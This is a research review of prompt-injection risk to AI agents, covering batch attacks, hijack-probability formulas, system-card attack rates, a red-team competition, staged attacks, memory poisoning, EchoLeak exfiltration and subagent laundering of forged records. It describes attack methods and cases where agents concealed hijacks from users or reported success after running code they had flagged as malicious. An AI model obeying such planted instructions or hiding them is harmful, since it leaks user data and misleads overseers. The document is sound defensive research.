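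Their benchmark, BatchSafeBench, uses 80 batches of five questions, half on mathematics and half on reading comprehension. The team paired each batch with 100 planted instructions, for 8,000 cases. Half of the instructions are to add something to each answer, such as a link to a phishing site. The rest are to change the answer itself, for example by subtracting one from every number. The second type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics from 92% to 25%.

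| Model | Five questions | Ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (small sample) | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 58.7% |

Doubling the batch from five questions to ten didn't raise the attack's success rate on any model, and it lowered the rate slightly on the two smallest. But the rate is measured per answer, so one planted instruction corrupts roughly twice as many answers in a batch of ten as in a batch of five. An attack on a larger batch therefore does more damage even if the model is no more likely to follow the instruction. The experiment didn't test batches smaller than five, so it can't show whether the rate rises between one question and five, like the early rise in the jailbreak tests.

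Planted instructions worked best in the first question, next best in the last and worst in the middle, whereas harmful questions were least likely to be answered when they came last. Most of the planted instructions are ordinary requests, so a model has little reason to refuse them. When Yue and Yao replaced the added text with offensive statements, success fell to between 10% and 31% on every model except DeepSeek-R1, which stayed at 95%. Diluting the harmfulness of an instruction to append a link doesn't help it succeed, because the model doesn't treat it as harmful.

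The team also replaced the activations of one attention head at a time in Llama-3.2-3B and measured how the output changed. An attention head is a small unit that selects which earlier text to draw on. A few heads accounted for much of the attack's effect, and these mostly attended to the planted instruction. If a few heads can attend to the instruction wherever it is, adding a few more questions wouldn't prevent that, which would fit the flat results in the table. However, the analysis covered only a small set of prompts.

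The scores are out of date, since the newest of the seven models is from January 2025. Newer models almost always ignore plain injections in files and web pages, as Guo and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The training behind that resistance may not help as much here, because the planted instruction is in the user's own message, where models are supposed to follow instructions, and the basic prompt had no instruction to keep the questions separate.

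### What carries over to agents

Some agents work in batches. A support agent might load twenty customers' messages with one tool call and draft all the replies together. One customer could then plant an instruction that applies to every reply. This is the same as Yue and Yao's attack, except that the messages arrive as tool output, which a well-trained model should trust less.

The Lisbon assistant is a less obvious case. Its user sends three jobs in one message, but the assistant handles them in a series of separate actions rather than in a single reply. The pressure to complete every item on a list, which seems to drive the batch jailbreak, may be much weaker when the assistant only has to choose its next action at each step.

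The jailbreak tests also involve a different signal from ordinary injections. In those tests, the signal that a question is harmful fades. Resisting an ordinary injection depends on the signal that an instruction didn't come from the user. That signal could also fade as tasks accumulate, but none of the batch experiments measured it. Ye and colleagues' role probes, which estimate who a model treats as the source of a passage, could test this in agents with one, three and six tasks.

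Guo and colleagues vary the number of tasks an agent handles by combining coding jobs, and attacks succeeded less often on the combined jobs. This makes it unlikely that adding a second job always causes the jump from nearly 0% to over 50% seen in the batch tests, though it doesn't prove that extra tasks protect an agent.

When ten agents run in parallel and each handles one customer in its own context, an instruction in one customer's message can't reach the other nine replies. The same is true when a company's servers process many users' prompts at once on one chip. Engineers also call this batching, but each prompt keeps its own context. The risk returns if an orchestrator pastes the ten agents' reports into a single prompt and acts on them together.

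## How the risk adds up over many steps and many sources

Extra work usually requires an agent to read more, and an attacker can plant instructions in any page or email it reads. The total risk therefore grows even if the agent's resistance stays the same. It grows more slowly than the simplest formula predicts because the agent's failures cluster on particular attacks and particular tasks. Attacks that unfold over several steps add a different risk because they sometimes work on models that ignore the same instruction when it arrives all at once.

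### The chance of at least one hijack

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n is hard to use because n is the number of planted instructions an agent reads, which users rarely know. They have a better idea of how many items the agent reads in total. Let n now be that total, q the share of items that attackers have poisoned, and p, as before, the susceptibility per encounter.

An item hijacks the agent only if an attacker has poisoned it and the agent obeys it, which has a probability of qp. The agent gets past one item safely with probability 1 − qp and, if the items are independent, past all n with probability (1 − qp)^n. The chance of at least one hijack is

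1 − (1 − qp)^n.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items, of which 1% contain a planted instruction, and obeys 5% of those instructions. Each item then has a 0.0005 chance of hijacking the agent. The chance that none of them does is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one hijack is about 39%.

When qp is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−nqp), which depends only on the product nqp. That product is the average number of hijacks, 0.5 in this example. In the next table, q stays at 1%.

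| Items read | Chance of a hijack if p = 5% | Chance of a hijack if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 39% |

If training makes an agent a tenth as susceptible to hijacking, users could cancel out that improvement by giving the agent ten times as much to read.

The 1% share is for illustration and is probably far too high for ordinary browsing. Items also differ. If item i has its own share q_i and susceptibility p_i, the chance of at least one hijack becomes

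1 − (1 − q_1·p_1)(1 − q_2·p_2) … (1 − q_n·p_n),

and a few risky sources can outweigh hundreds of safe ones. Ten unfamiliar travel sites may matter more than 200 emails from colleagues.

### Why failures are not independent

Suppose one attacker has put the same text on ten of the pages an agent reads, and the model's average susceptibility is again 5%. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. But if 5% of attack texts always work on this model and the rest never do, ten copies are no more dangerous than one, and the chance stays at 5%.

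The average number of successes is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second, most attackers never succeed and a few succeed on every page.

More generally, let P be the model's susceptibility to a particular text, which varies from text to text around an average of p. After m encounters with one text, the chance of at least one success is

1 − E[(1 − P)^m] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^m.

The inequality holds because (1 − x)^m is a convex function of x. When an agent encounters the same text repeatedly, the formula that assumes independence overstates the chance that the agent is ever hijacked. But if a company runs thousands of copies of one model, a text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many of the others.

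Varied attacks raise the risk. If the ten pages carry ten different texts, each aimed at a different weakness, the total risk comes closer to the sum of the individual risks. It can't exceed that sum, m·p, which is 50% here. Ten encounters with the same average susceptibility can therefore produce a total risk anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Persistence in the context could add to the risk too. If every later step gave an injection a fresh chance s, one that stayed for k steps would have an overall susceptibility of

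p = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

With s at 1% and 20 remaining steps, p would be 18%, and material read early in a run would be much more dangerous than material read near the end. But 18% is probably too high, because Nguyen and colleagues' run-length results suggest that later steps aren't independent chances for a hijack.

### What repeated attacks on real models show

Some developers now publish how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, so we can check the independent formula. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's models. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks it considered very strong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and success rates against competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

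VentureBeat reports results from Claude Opus 4.6's system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. The results include attacks on an agent that operates a graphical interface. TechFeed reports figures for two later models on a benchmark called IPI (indirect prompt injection), which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The benchmark uses 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios.

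| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

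The measured figure is below the independent prediction in every row, and the gap is widest after many attempts. The Opus 4.5 results fit a simple model in which attacks never work in 37% of the test cases and have a 7.5% chance of working per attempt in the other 63%. This model gives a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Two adjustable numbers can fit three figures fairly easily, so this isn't strong evidence for that exact split. But it shows how an agent can fail often in some jobs and resist attacks almost indefinitely in others.

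The same model's resistance to hijacking can also vary greatly between kinds of work. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any added safeguards. Willison (2026) describes another test, where 6,000 attempts against an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 failed. The assistant's prompt included explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of an email's content.

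A broader range of tasks can therefore raise an agent's risk even if the agent reads no more than before. A coding agent that also gets a graphical browser may take on most of the browser's risk, even if it opens only a few pages. Those few pages would account for most of the result in the formula with separate values for each item.

If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05% per attempt (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,400 more attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison cautions that past failures don't guarantee that nobody will find a better attack, and he still advises against using such agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

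Newer models have done better, partly because of safeguards around the model. In browser tests without those safeguards and with reasoning switched on, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the same kind of calculation, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark.

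OpenAI's figures are harder to convert into a risk over many attempts. VentureBeat found a single robustness score in the GPT-5.5 system card, 0.963 against known attacks on connectors (the links between the model and outside services), compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If these scores are shares of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, but one score for known attacks isn't enough to work out how quickly the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures against attacks made directly through chat and more against those made through tools and outside content.

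### The public competition

The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues shows where failures cluster. In each of 41 scenarios, participants wrote text for one fixed place in an otherwise prepared conversation between a user and an agent. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker writes the text of a fake marketing message to try to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

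Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Most attacks also had to leave no sign of the hijack in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks.

The published rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are lower than the rate of hijacking itself because they count only attempts in which the agent's reply also hid the attack. An agent that emails away a user's file has been hijacked even if it tells the user afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the attack in only about a quarter of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts.

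Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the main rounds, an average of 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Some of this gap probably arose because participants spread their effort unevenly, but the gap also fits the clustering in Anthropic's figures. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios.

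Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on one of the Claude or GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, an attack that had succeeded once was therefore about a hundred times as likely to succeed as an average attempt. This is direct evidence that susceptibility varies greatly from one attack text to another.

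Failures also overlapped between models. The rerun set included 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and these worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. Using several different models would therefore give some protection against crude attacks but much less against the best ones.

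The reruns provide the competition's clearest comparison between generations of Google's models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. But the comparison favours the newer model, because participants couldn't tune their attacks against it.

### Repeated attempts and repeated encounters

In the formula, a hundred attempts by one attacker in a test count the same as a hundred poisoned pages that an agent reads on the web, but the attempts in the test should usually be more dangerous. The attacker can watch each failure and revise the text. People who poison web pages usually don't know what the agent did with the other pages, and many will have copied the same few templates.

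Repeated attempts also tend to target one job, while an agent's encounters are spread over everything it does. If attackers can't succeed at all in some jobs, a hundred attempts on one of those jobs will all fail, but a hundred encounters across different jobs are more likely to include one where the agent is weak. When a careless attacker uses a fixed text, variety in the agent's work could add more risk than repetition does.

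The injections an agent encounters within one run also share a context. An agent that has just recognised a crude injection might be more suspicious of the next one, or it might not connect the two. A test can't show which happens if each attempt starts separately from the same conversation.

The distinction no longer holds when attackers can practise. Someone who buys access to the same agent can make a hundred attempts in private and publish only the text that worked. The one-attempt figure then greatly understates the risk when the agent first encounters that text. The high success rates in the competition's reruns show that such text often keeps working. The figure after a hundred attempts is the better guide to the risk from this kind of attacker.

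The risk also depends on the attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios tested, compared with 13% for human testers. It also outperformed human participants at attacking GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the public competition. A measurement of a model's susceptibility can therefore become outdated as attackers get better tools, even if the model doesn't change.

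### Does an injection lose force later in a run?

An attacker might control the first page an agent reads or only the third. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* tests whether this matters, using GPT-4o-mini on 20 short office tasks such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report. Each task has a planned sequence of three tools. The experiment plants the same instruction in one of the first five tool results and runs each task once per position.

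Attack success fell from 60% when the injection was in the first result to zero when it was in the fourth or fifth, mostly because agents finished before they reached it. For instance, when a user asked about the week's meetings, the agent could answer from the calendar lookup alone, so it never made the contact lookup where the second version placed its injection. The next table separates exposure from susceptibility.

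| Tool result with the injection | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that reached it | Share of those that obeyed | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 67% | 44–84% |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 57% | 25–84% |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 29% | 8–64% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–79% |

Between the first and second results, the share of runs that reached the injection fell from 90% to 35%, while the share that obeyed hardly changed. The later decline in obedience could be real, but the samples are tiny. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between the first and third rows, so chance could easily explain it.

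One of the two successes in the third row isn't a late injection, because the agent called the third tool first. Without that run, one agent in six obeyed. The "reached it" column is approximate because it is inferred from the number of tools the agent called.

The paper hypothesizes that the decline comes from context saturation. By the third result, the agent has already processed two harmless ones that support the user's task, so an order to do something else would look less relevant. The dilution view predicts the opposite. The paper acknowledges that a selection effect could produce the same pattern, because only certain tasks lead an agent to make three tool calls.

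Agents did read further in some tasks, so exposure depends on the task. To summarise a report, for example, an agent has to find the file and then open it. In the four file tasks, an injection in the second result worked three times, while one in the first result worked twice. An attacker who knows the usual order of work can put the injection where the agent has to look.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of what happens if an attacker poisons every result. Fifteen of the 20 tasks (75%) failed in at least one position. That is close to the 71% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) we would expect if failures in the first three positions were independent. But no run contained more than one injection, so the experiment doesn't test how several would interact.

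Wording changed the results about as much as position did. When the injection was in the first tool result, a plain instruction succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection in any position, partly because it didn't always see one. In 9 of the 20 runs with an injection in the first tool result, it answered the request without calling a tool.

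The experiment also varied the maximum number of turns an agent could take. Attacks succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with a cap of three turns, 12 with a cap of five and 13 with a cap of seven, which matches the abstract's description of success as stable. A diagram of the study's design gives 10%, 65% and 65% for injections in the first result, but the 10% is almost certainly an error. The stable success rate is weak evidence about longer tasks, because most agents finished within three tool calls and rarely needed the extra turns.

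### Attacks that build up over several steps

In the attacks discussed so far, each planted text is a separate chance to hijack the agent. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks whose parts depend on each other. Its benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including workplaces and online shops. In two of its five attack types, the user is the attacker, so those are closer to jailbreaks. In the other three, the attacker plants material in what the agent reads.

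The first of these, task injection, links the attacker's order to the user's request through a plausible intermediate step, because agents tend to reject a sudden order that has nothing to do with the request. Suppose the user wants an event added to a calendar and the attacker wants an email sent. One planted text gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, and what it finds there gives it a reason to send the email.

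One language model plans the attack route, a second writes the planted texts and revises them in response to the agent's actions, and a third judges whether the attack succeeded. The attacker gets up to five turns for task injection, 15 for objective drifting and 12 for memory poisoning.

Objective drifting is more gradual. A user might ask a shopping agent to find the cheapest suitable product, while an attacker fills product descriptions and search results with reasons to prefer a particular brand. No single description needs to contain an instruction.

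In memory poisoning, the attacker targets agents that store information for later sessions. The attacker hides notes in emails, code comments or product pages, worded to look like the user's preferences, and the agent saves them. Because of these stored preferences, the agent later carries out a request it would normally refuse or handle with care. In one example, the user asks the agent to post every line of a file of draft tweets. The false memories make automatic uploads seem normal, so the agent publishes a social security number that was in the file.

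The table shows success rates for the three attacks. The single-message column reports results for a standard injection that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | Single message | Staged task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
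| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

A staged attack needs every stage to work, so adding stages should make it less likely to succeed, all else being equal. If each of k stages succeeds with probability r, the whole attack succeeds with probability r^k. A staged attack can still succeed more often than a direct order if its stages are easy enough. For example, four stages that each work 70% of the time succeed together 24% of the time, far more often than a direct order that works 2% of the time. This may be what happened with GPT-5.1, although the benchmark doesn't report success rates for each stage.

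The comparison between single and staged messages is uneven because the single message has a fixed wording, while the staged attack adapts to the agent. Some of the improvement could therefore come from revision rather than staging. More rounds of revision also raised success rates, though by less than more turns did. A fairer test would give a single-message attacker the same models and the same number of revisions.

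Jiang and colleagues also report that attack success rises steadily with the maximum number of turns. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of task injection rose from zero with no turns to about 80% with five. Some rise is unavoidable, because an attack that succeeds within three turns also counts as a success when the limit is five. The results show that attackers benefit from longer interactions, but they aren't evidence that the agent's resistance weakens over time.

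The models' rankings change with the type of attack. GPT-5.1 almost never obeyed the single message, yet the attacker changed the model's objective in 74% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern. A shopping agent can reject commands from a web page and still be influenced by the page's product descriptions, because it has to weigh them to choose a product. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every task injection, failed more than a third of the memory tests.

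The benchmark paper lists GPT-5.1's overall average as 69.9%, which needs correction because the model's five attack types average 60.2%. The overall figures for the other models match their averages. The overall average also combines two user attacks with three environment attacks, so the separate columns are more useful for judging the risk of hijacking.

An attacker who stages an attack faces the same practical obstacles as one who spreads fragments across tool results, and the order in which the agent visits the planted places may matter too. An adaptive attacker must also see what the agent does and change later material before the agent reads it, which someone who edits a web page once and leaves can't do.

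Memory poisoning needs less coordination and has longer-lasting effects. A paragraph in an ordinary context disappears when the run ends, but a false memory can return whenever a later request retrieves it. So the number of items an agent reads today understates its exposure, because something it read last month may still influence it.

### Does reading more documents expose or protect an agent?

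A research agent that reads fifty search results instead of five has more chances to encounter a planted instruction, but it also reads more clean text, which might dilute the attack or contradict a false claim. Which effect is stronger depends on how the poisoned documents reached the agent and what they contain.

In one simplified case, 1% of all documents are poisoned and the agent encounters them at random. In another, an attacker has written five documents to rank first for the agent's query.

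| Documents read | Random case: chance of meeting at least one poisoned document | Targeted case: poisoned share of what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 100% |
| 20 | 18% | 25% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |

In the random case, an agent that reads fifty documents instead of five encounters ten times as many planted instructions on average. For the overall risk to stay the same, the agent would have to become about a tenth as likely to follow each one. Nothing in the padding experiments suggests a drop that large, so an agent that reads more random documents is probably easier to hijack overall.

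In the targeted case, the agent reads the poisoned documents even if it reads only five in total, and reading more adds only clean text. If the poisoned documents contain an instruction, the clean ones may not reduce the risk much. A hotel review doesn't contradict an order to send an email, and the agent can do harm by obeying just one such order. The small effects of filler again suggest that the risk would stay about the same as the agent reads more.

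With false information, by contrast, further reading should protect the agent, provided that the clean documents cover the same point and the agent compares them rather than trusting the first answer. If the first five documents all give the same wrong price, an agent that stops there has no reason to doubt it, but an agent that reads 45 more may find that they all disagree. Copies of one false claim can weaken this protection by looking like independent confirmation.

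The number of separate questions an agent searches for probably matters more than the number of documents it reads for each one. If it reads fifty results for one popular question, plenty of them are likely to be honest pages. An attacker has more chances when the agent reads a single result for each of fifty questions, because any of those results could be a planted page, and some of the questions may be on obscure subjects where such a page has little competition. A user who asks for a broad report may set off many of these narrow searches without noticing.

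Agents also decide when they have read enough. In the depth experiment, 13 of the 20 runs with an injection in the second tool result ended before the agent reached it. An instruction to be thorough or to check every source would remove some of that accidental protection. But it might also help the agent catch false information, so the advice to read less isn't always safe.

Attackers can sometimes send instructions to an agent instead of waiting for it to find them. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, let an attacker do this by email. The security firm Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it. Willison describes the attack as an extended form of a familiar data leak, in which planted instructions get an assistant to collect private data and put it into the address of a link to the attacker's server. The attacker first had to get the instructions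 past Microsoft's injection classifiers.

The formula's q describes such an attack poorly, because the risk depends on the chance that the assistant retrieves the poisoned message while it has access to something worth stealing, rather than on the share of poisoned messages in the mailbox, which could be one in a hundred thousand. A sender can try to raise that chance by writing about subjects the recipient is likely to ask about.

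## Does dividing the work among subagents protect or expose?

Delegating the reading to a weaker subagent can make a system accept forgeries that its orchestrator would detect, while an equally strong subagent seems to do little harm. The number of subagents matters less, and tests that vary it have given conflicting results on whether more subagents help or hurt. Most of the evidence on planted instructions, as opposed to forged facts, comes from older models.

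### Containment and handover

The case for delegating work to subagents is that it keeps their contexts separate. An operating system gives each program its own memory, partly so that programs can't interfere with each other. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents could do something similar by giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs. The agents it examined had no deliberate policy for this, and any separation was a side effect of summarising a context that had grown too long.

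Subagents provide some separation as a by-product. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which only the orchestrator knows about all the other agents, so a hijacked subagent should know too little to do much harm elsewhere. If the Lisbon assistant sent a subagent to read the ten web pages, that subagent would not have the passport scan in its context and could not send email.

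A system can have several agents without this separation. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested simulated kitchen robots that shared a single model call, which read every robot's observations and chose every robot's next action. Text planted in one robot's observations could affect what the others did. Giving each robot its own call reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and ran each attack five times per condition, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

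The case against delegation is that a subagent's report may leave out the evidence of a fraud, and the agent that receives the report may still trust it more than it would trust a web page.

### How a subagent launders an attacker's text

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this trust. In the paper's simplest attack, a user asks to see a file, and the subagent that opens it finds a fake error message saying that the file must be run as a program before it can be read. The subagent reports the error. The orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, tells another subagent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

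In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Here the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator in a subagent's status report, which hides where the request came from.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. A malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator. Standard injections worked in at most 1% of attempts. Some subagents recognised the danger, but this didn't always stop the attack. In several runs, a coding agent added warnings to code it had identified as malicious, then reported success. The orchestrator then had the agent run the code.

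The comparison tested both kinds of attack on multi-agent systems, so it shows that a fake error works better than a plain order. It doesn't show that a single agent would have resisted the fake error. The models also date from 2024.

Naik and colleagues compared a single agent with an orchestrated one. They planted an injection in the public table of an employee database and waited for a user with access to the private table to ask a harmless question. The injection was an instruction for the database agent to fetch everyone's social security numbers from the private table. In the main version, the orchestrator then had to get a second subagent to email the numbers to the attacker. A lone database agent can't send email, so for that comparison the attacker's goal was to copy the numbers into the public table.

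The next table gives the average number of user queries per successful attack on the medium-sized database, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system.

| Model | Copying: database agent alone | Copying: with an orchestrator | Emailing: two subagents | Emailing: four subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
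| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | no successes | no successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no successes | 450 | no successes | no successes |

With one database size, adding an orchestrator running the same model made GPT-4.1 leak about five times as often. Both GPT-4.1 models also leaked more often with an orchestrator on the other two sizes, while Gemini leaked slightly less often on all three. The figures for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 rest on one or two successes each. Laundering would explain the GPT-4.1 results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

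Mixing models had a larger effect. When every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, no email attack succeeded. When Claude was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the subagents, one query in 6 to 16 led to a leak, not much better than the one in 4 to 9 when GPT-4.1-mini filled every role. When GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator and Claude ran the subagents, the attack succeeded in only two of six settings, at rates of one in 84 and one in 250.

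Naik and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the injection in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude had no direct sign of an attack. But GPT-4.1-mini was also in charge of sending the email, so its role as reader may not explain the whole difference.

### Forged records and a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby studied the weaker reader more closely in November 2026, using two commercial coding agents and forged facts. Each of their 180 test items pairs a short piece of fiction that establishes a fact, such as who designed a treaty, with a question that has two possible answers. The setting is fictional so that models can't answer from memory.

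The agent has to find the answer in a store of files, one of which is the genuine record. The attacker can't remove that record but adds one or more forgeries that support a wrong answer. A careful reader can spot a forgery because it is older than the record it claims to correct and lacks the archive reference that every genuine record has. An agent fails if it answers correctly without the forgeries but gives the attacker's answer with them.

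The forgeries came in several forms. A "correction" was a false notice that the record had been amended, an "annotation" was a note in which a senior archivist said the record had been misread, and "repetition" was several later sources making the same false claim. A "combination" used all three, with five forged documents in a store of 35 files.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker subagent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows failures out of 180.

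| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker subagent | Orchestrator with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, combination | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combination | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
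| Codex, correction | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | not tested | 0 | not tested |

The first row shows the clearest result. Opus 5 fell for the combined forgery once when it read the files itself, 75 times when Haiku 4.5 read them, and never when another copy of Opus 5 read them.

Two controls support the view that the weakness of the subagent doing the reading matters more than delegation itself. Delegating to an equally strong subagent caused almost no failures. When the store contained no forgeries, delegating to the weaker model never produced a wrong answer in either product, so ordinary losses in summarising can't explain the failures.

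Wang and Mannby also built a simple agent that let them pair any two models as orchestrator and subagent. Against repetition, three orchestrators working alone never failed in 540 runs. With Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator, 4 of 180 runs failed when the subagent was also Opus 4.6, 98 when it was GPT-4o-mini, 118 when it was GPT-3.5-turbo and 148 when it was gpt-oss-20b. Small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive gave similar results, with failures in none of the 59 direct runs and 32 of the 60 delegated ones.

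In a third control, the subagent received the same question the orchestrator would have answered, instead of a request to summarise the files. This was possible only in the home-made agent, so in the commercial products, reading directly and delegating also differ in how the request is worded.

The claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is a little too strong. Against the combined forgery, Claude Code with a Haiku subagent failed about half as often as Haiku alone. Against the annotation, the system failed on 20 facts and Haiku alone failed on 22, but only five facts were the same. Haiku alone had answered the system's other 15 correctly, so the system wasn't simply passing on a fixed set of Haiku's mistakes. Chance explains part of the difference in which facts failed, since two measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

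### What the handover loses

Claude Code shows users what a subagent reports, so Wang and Mannby could check what information was lost. When Opus 5 read the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96.

The system failed in 54 of 84 runs (64%) when the summary left the warning out, and still failed in 21 of 96 (22%) when the summary included it. The omission probably matters, but Opus 5 also made worse use of a warning in a summary than of the same evidence in the file.

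The annotation results complicate this explanation. Haiku dropped the warning even more often, in 125 of 180 summaries. But the system failed in 13% of the runs where the warning was dropped and 7% of the runs where it was kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another test, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it came as a subagent's result and 46% of the time when the same words came as a message from a fellow agent.

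Wang and Mannby suggest that when an orchestrator delegates, it no longer has an occasion to verify the evidence itself. Against the combined forgery, the orchestrator used its tools for an average of 6.3 turns when it worked alone and 3.2 when it delegated. If it opens the files, it is likely to find the genuine record and notice that the dates conflict. If it receives a neat summary instead, it has less reason to look further.

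The researchers present this as a hypothesis, because delegation changes both the number of turns and what the orchestrator sees. A direct test would keep the delegation and either require or forbid one check of the original record, but they haven't run it. In Claude Code, the orchestrator couldn't open the record even if it was suspicious, because the researchers had removed its file tools to force it to delegate. In Codex, the orchestrator kept its tools but had instructions to leave the reading to the subagent.

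In another experiment, an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to one of five strong models. These models had no access to the evidence and repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. This is not very surprising, because a model that has only a false report can't tell that it is false. When the researchers also supplied the original record, the same models made no errors in 780 runs.

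### How far the forged-record result reaches

Both products normally let the orchestrator decide whether to delegate. The experiment forced it to delegate, so the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer. An orchestrator with its file tools might sometimes check the source itself. In a smaller test, telling the orchestrator that the store might be unreliable cut failures from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

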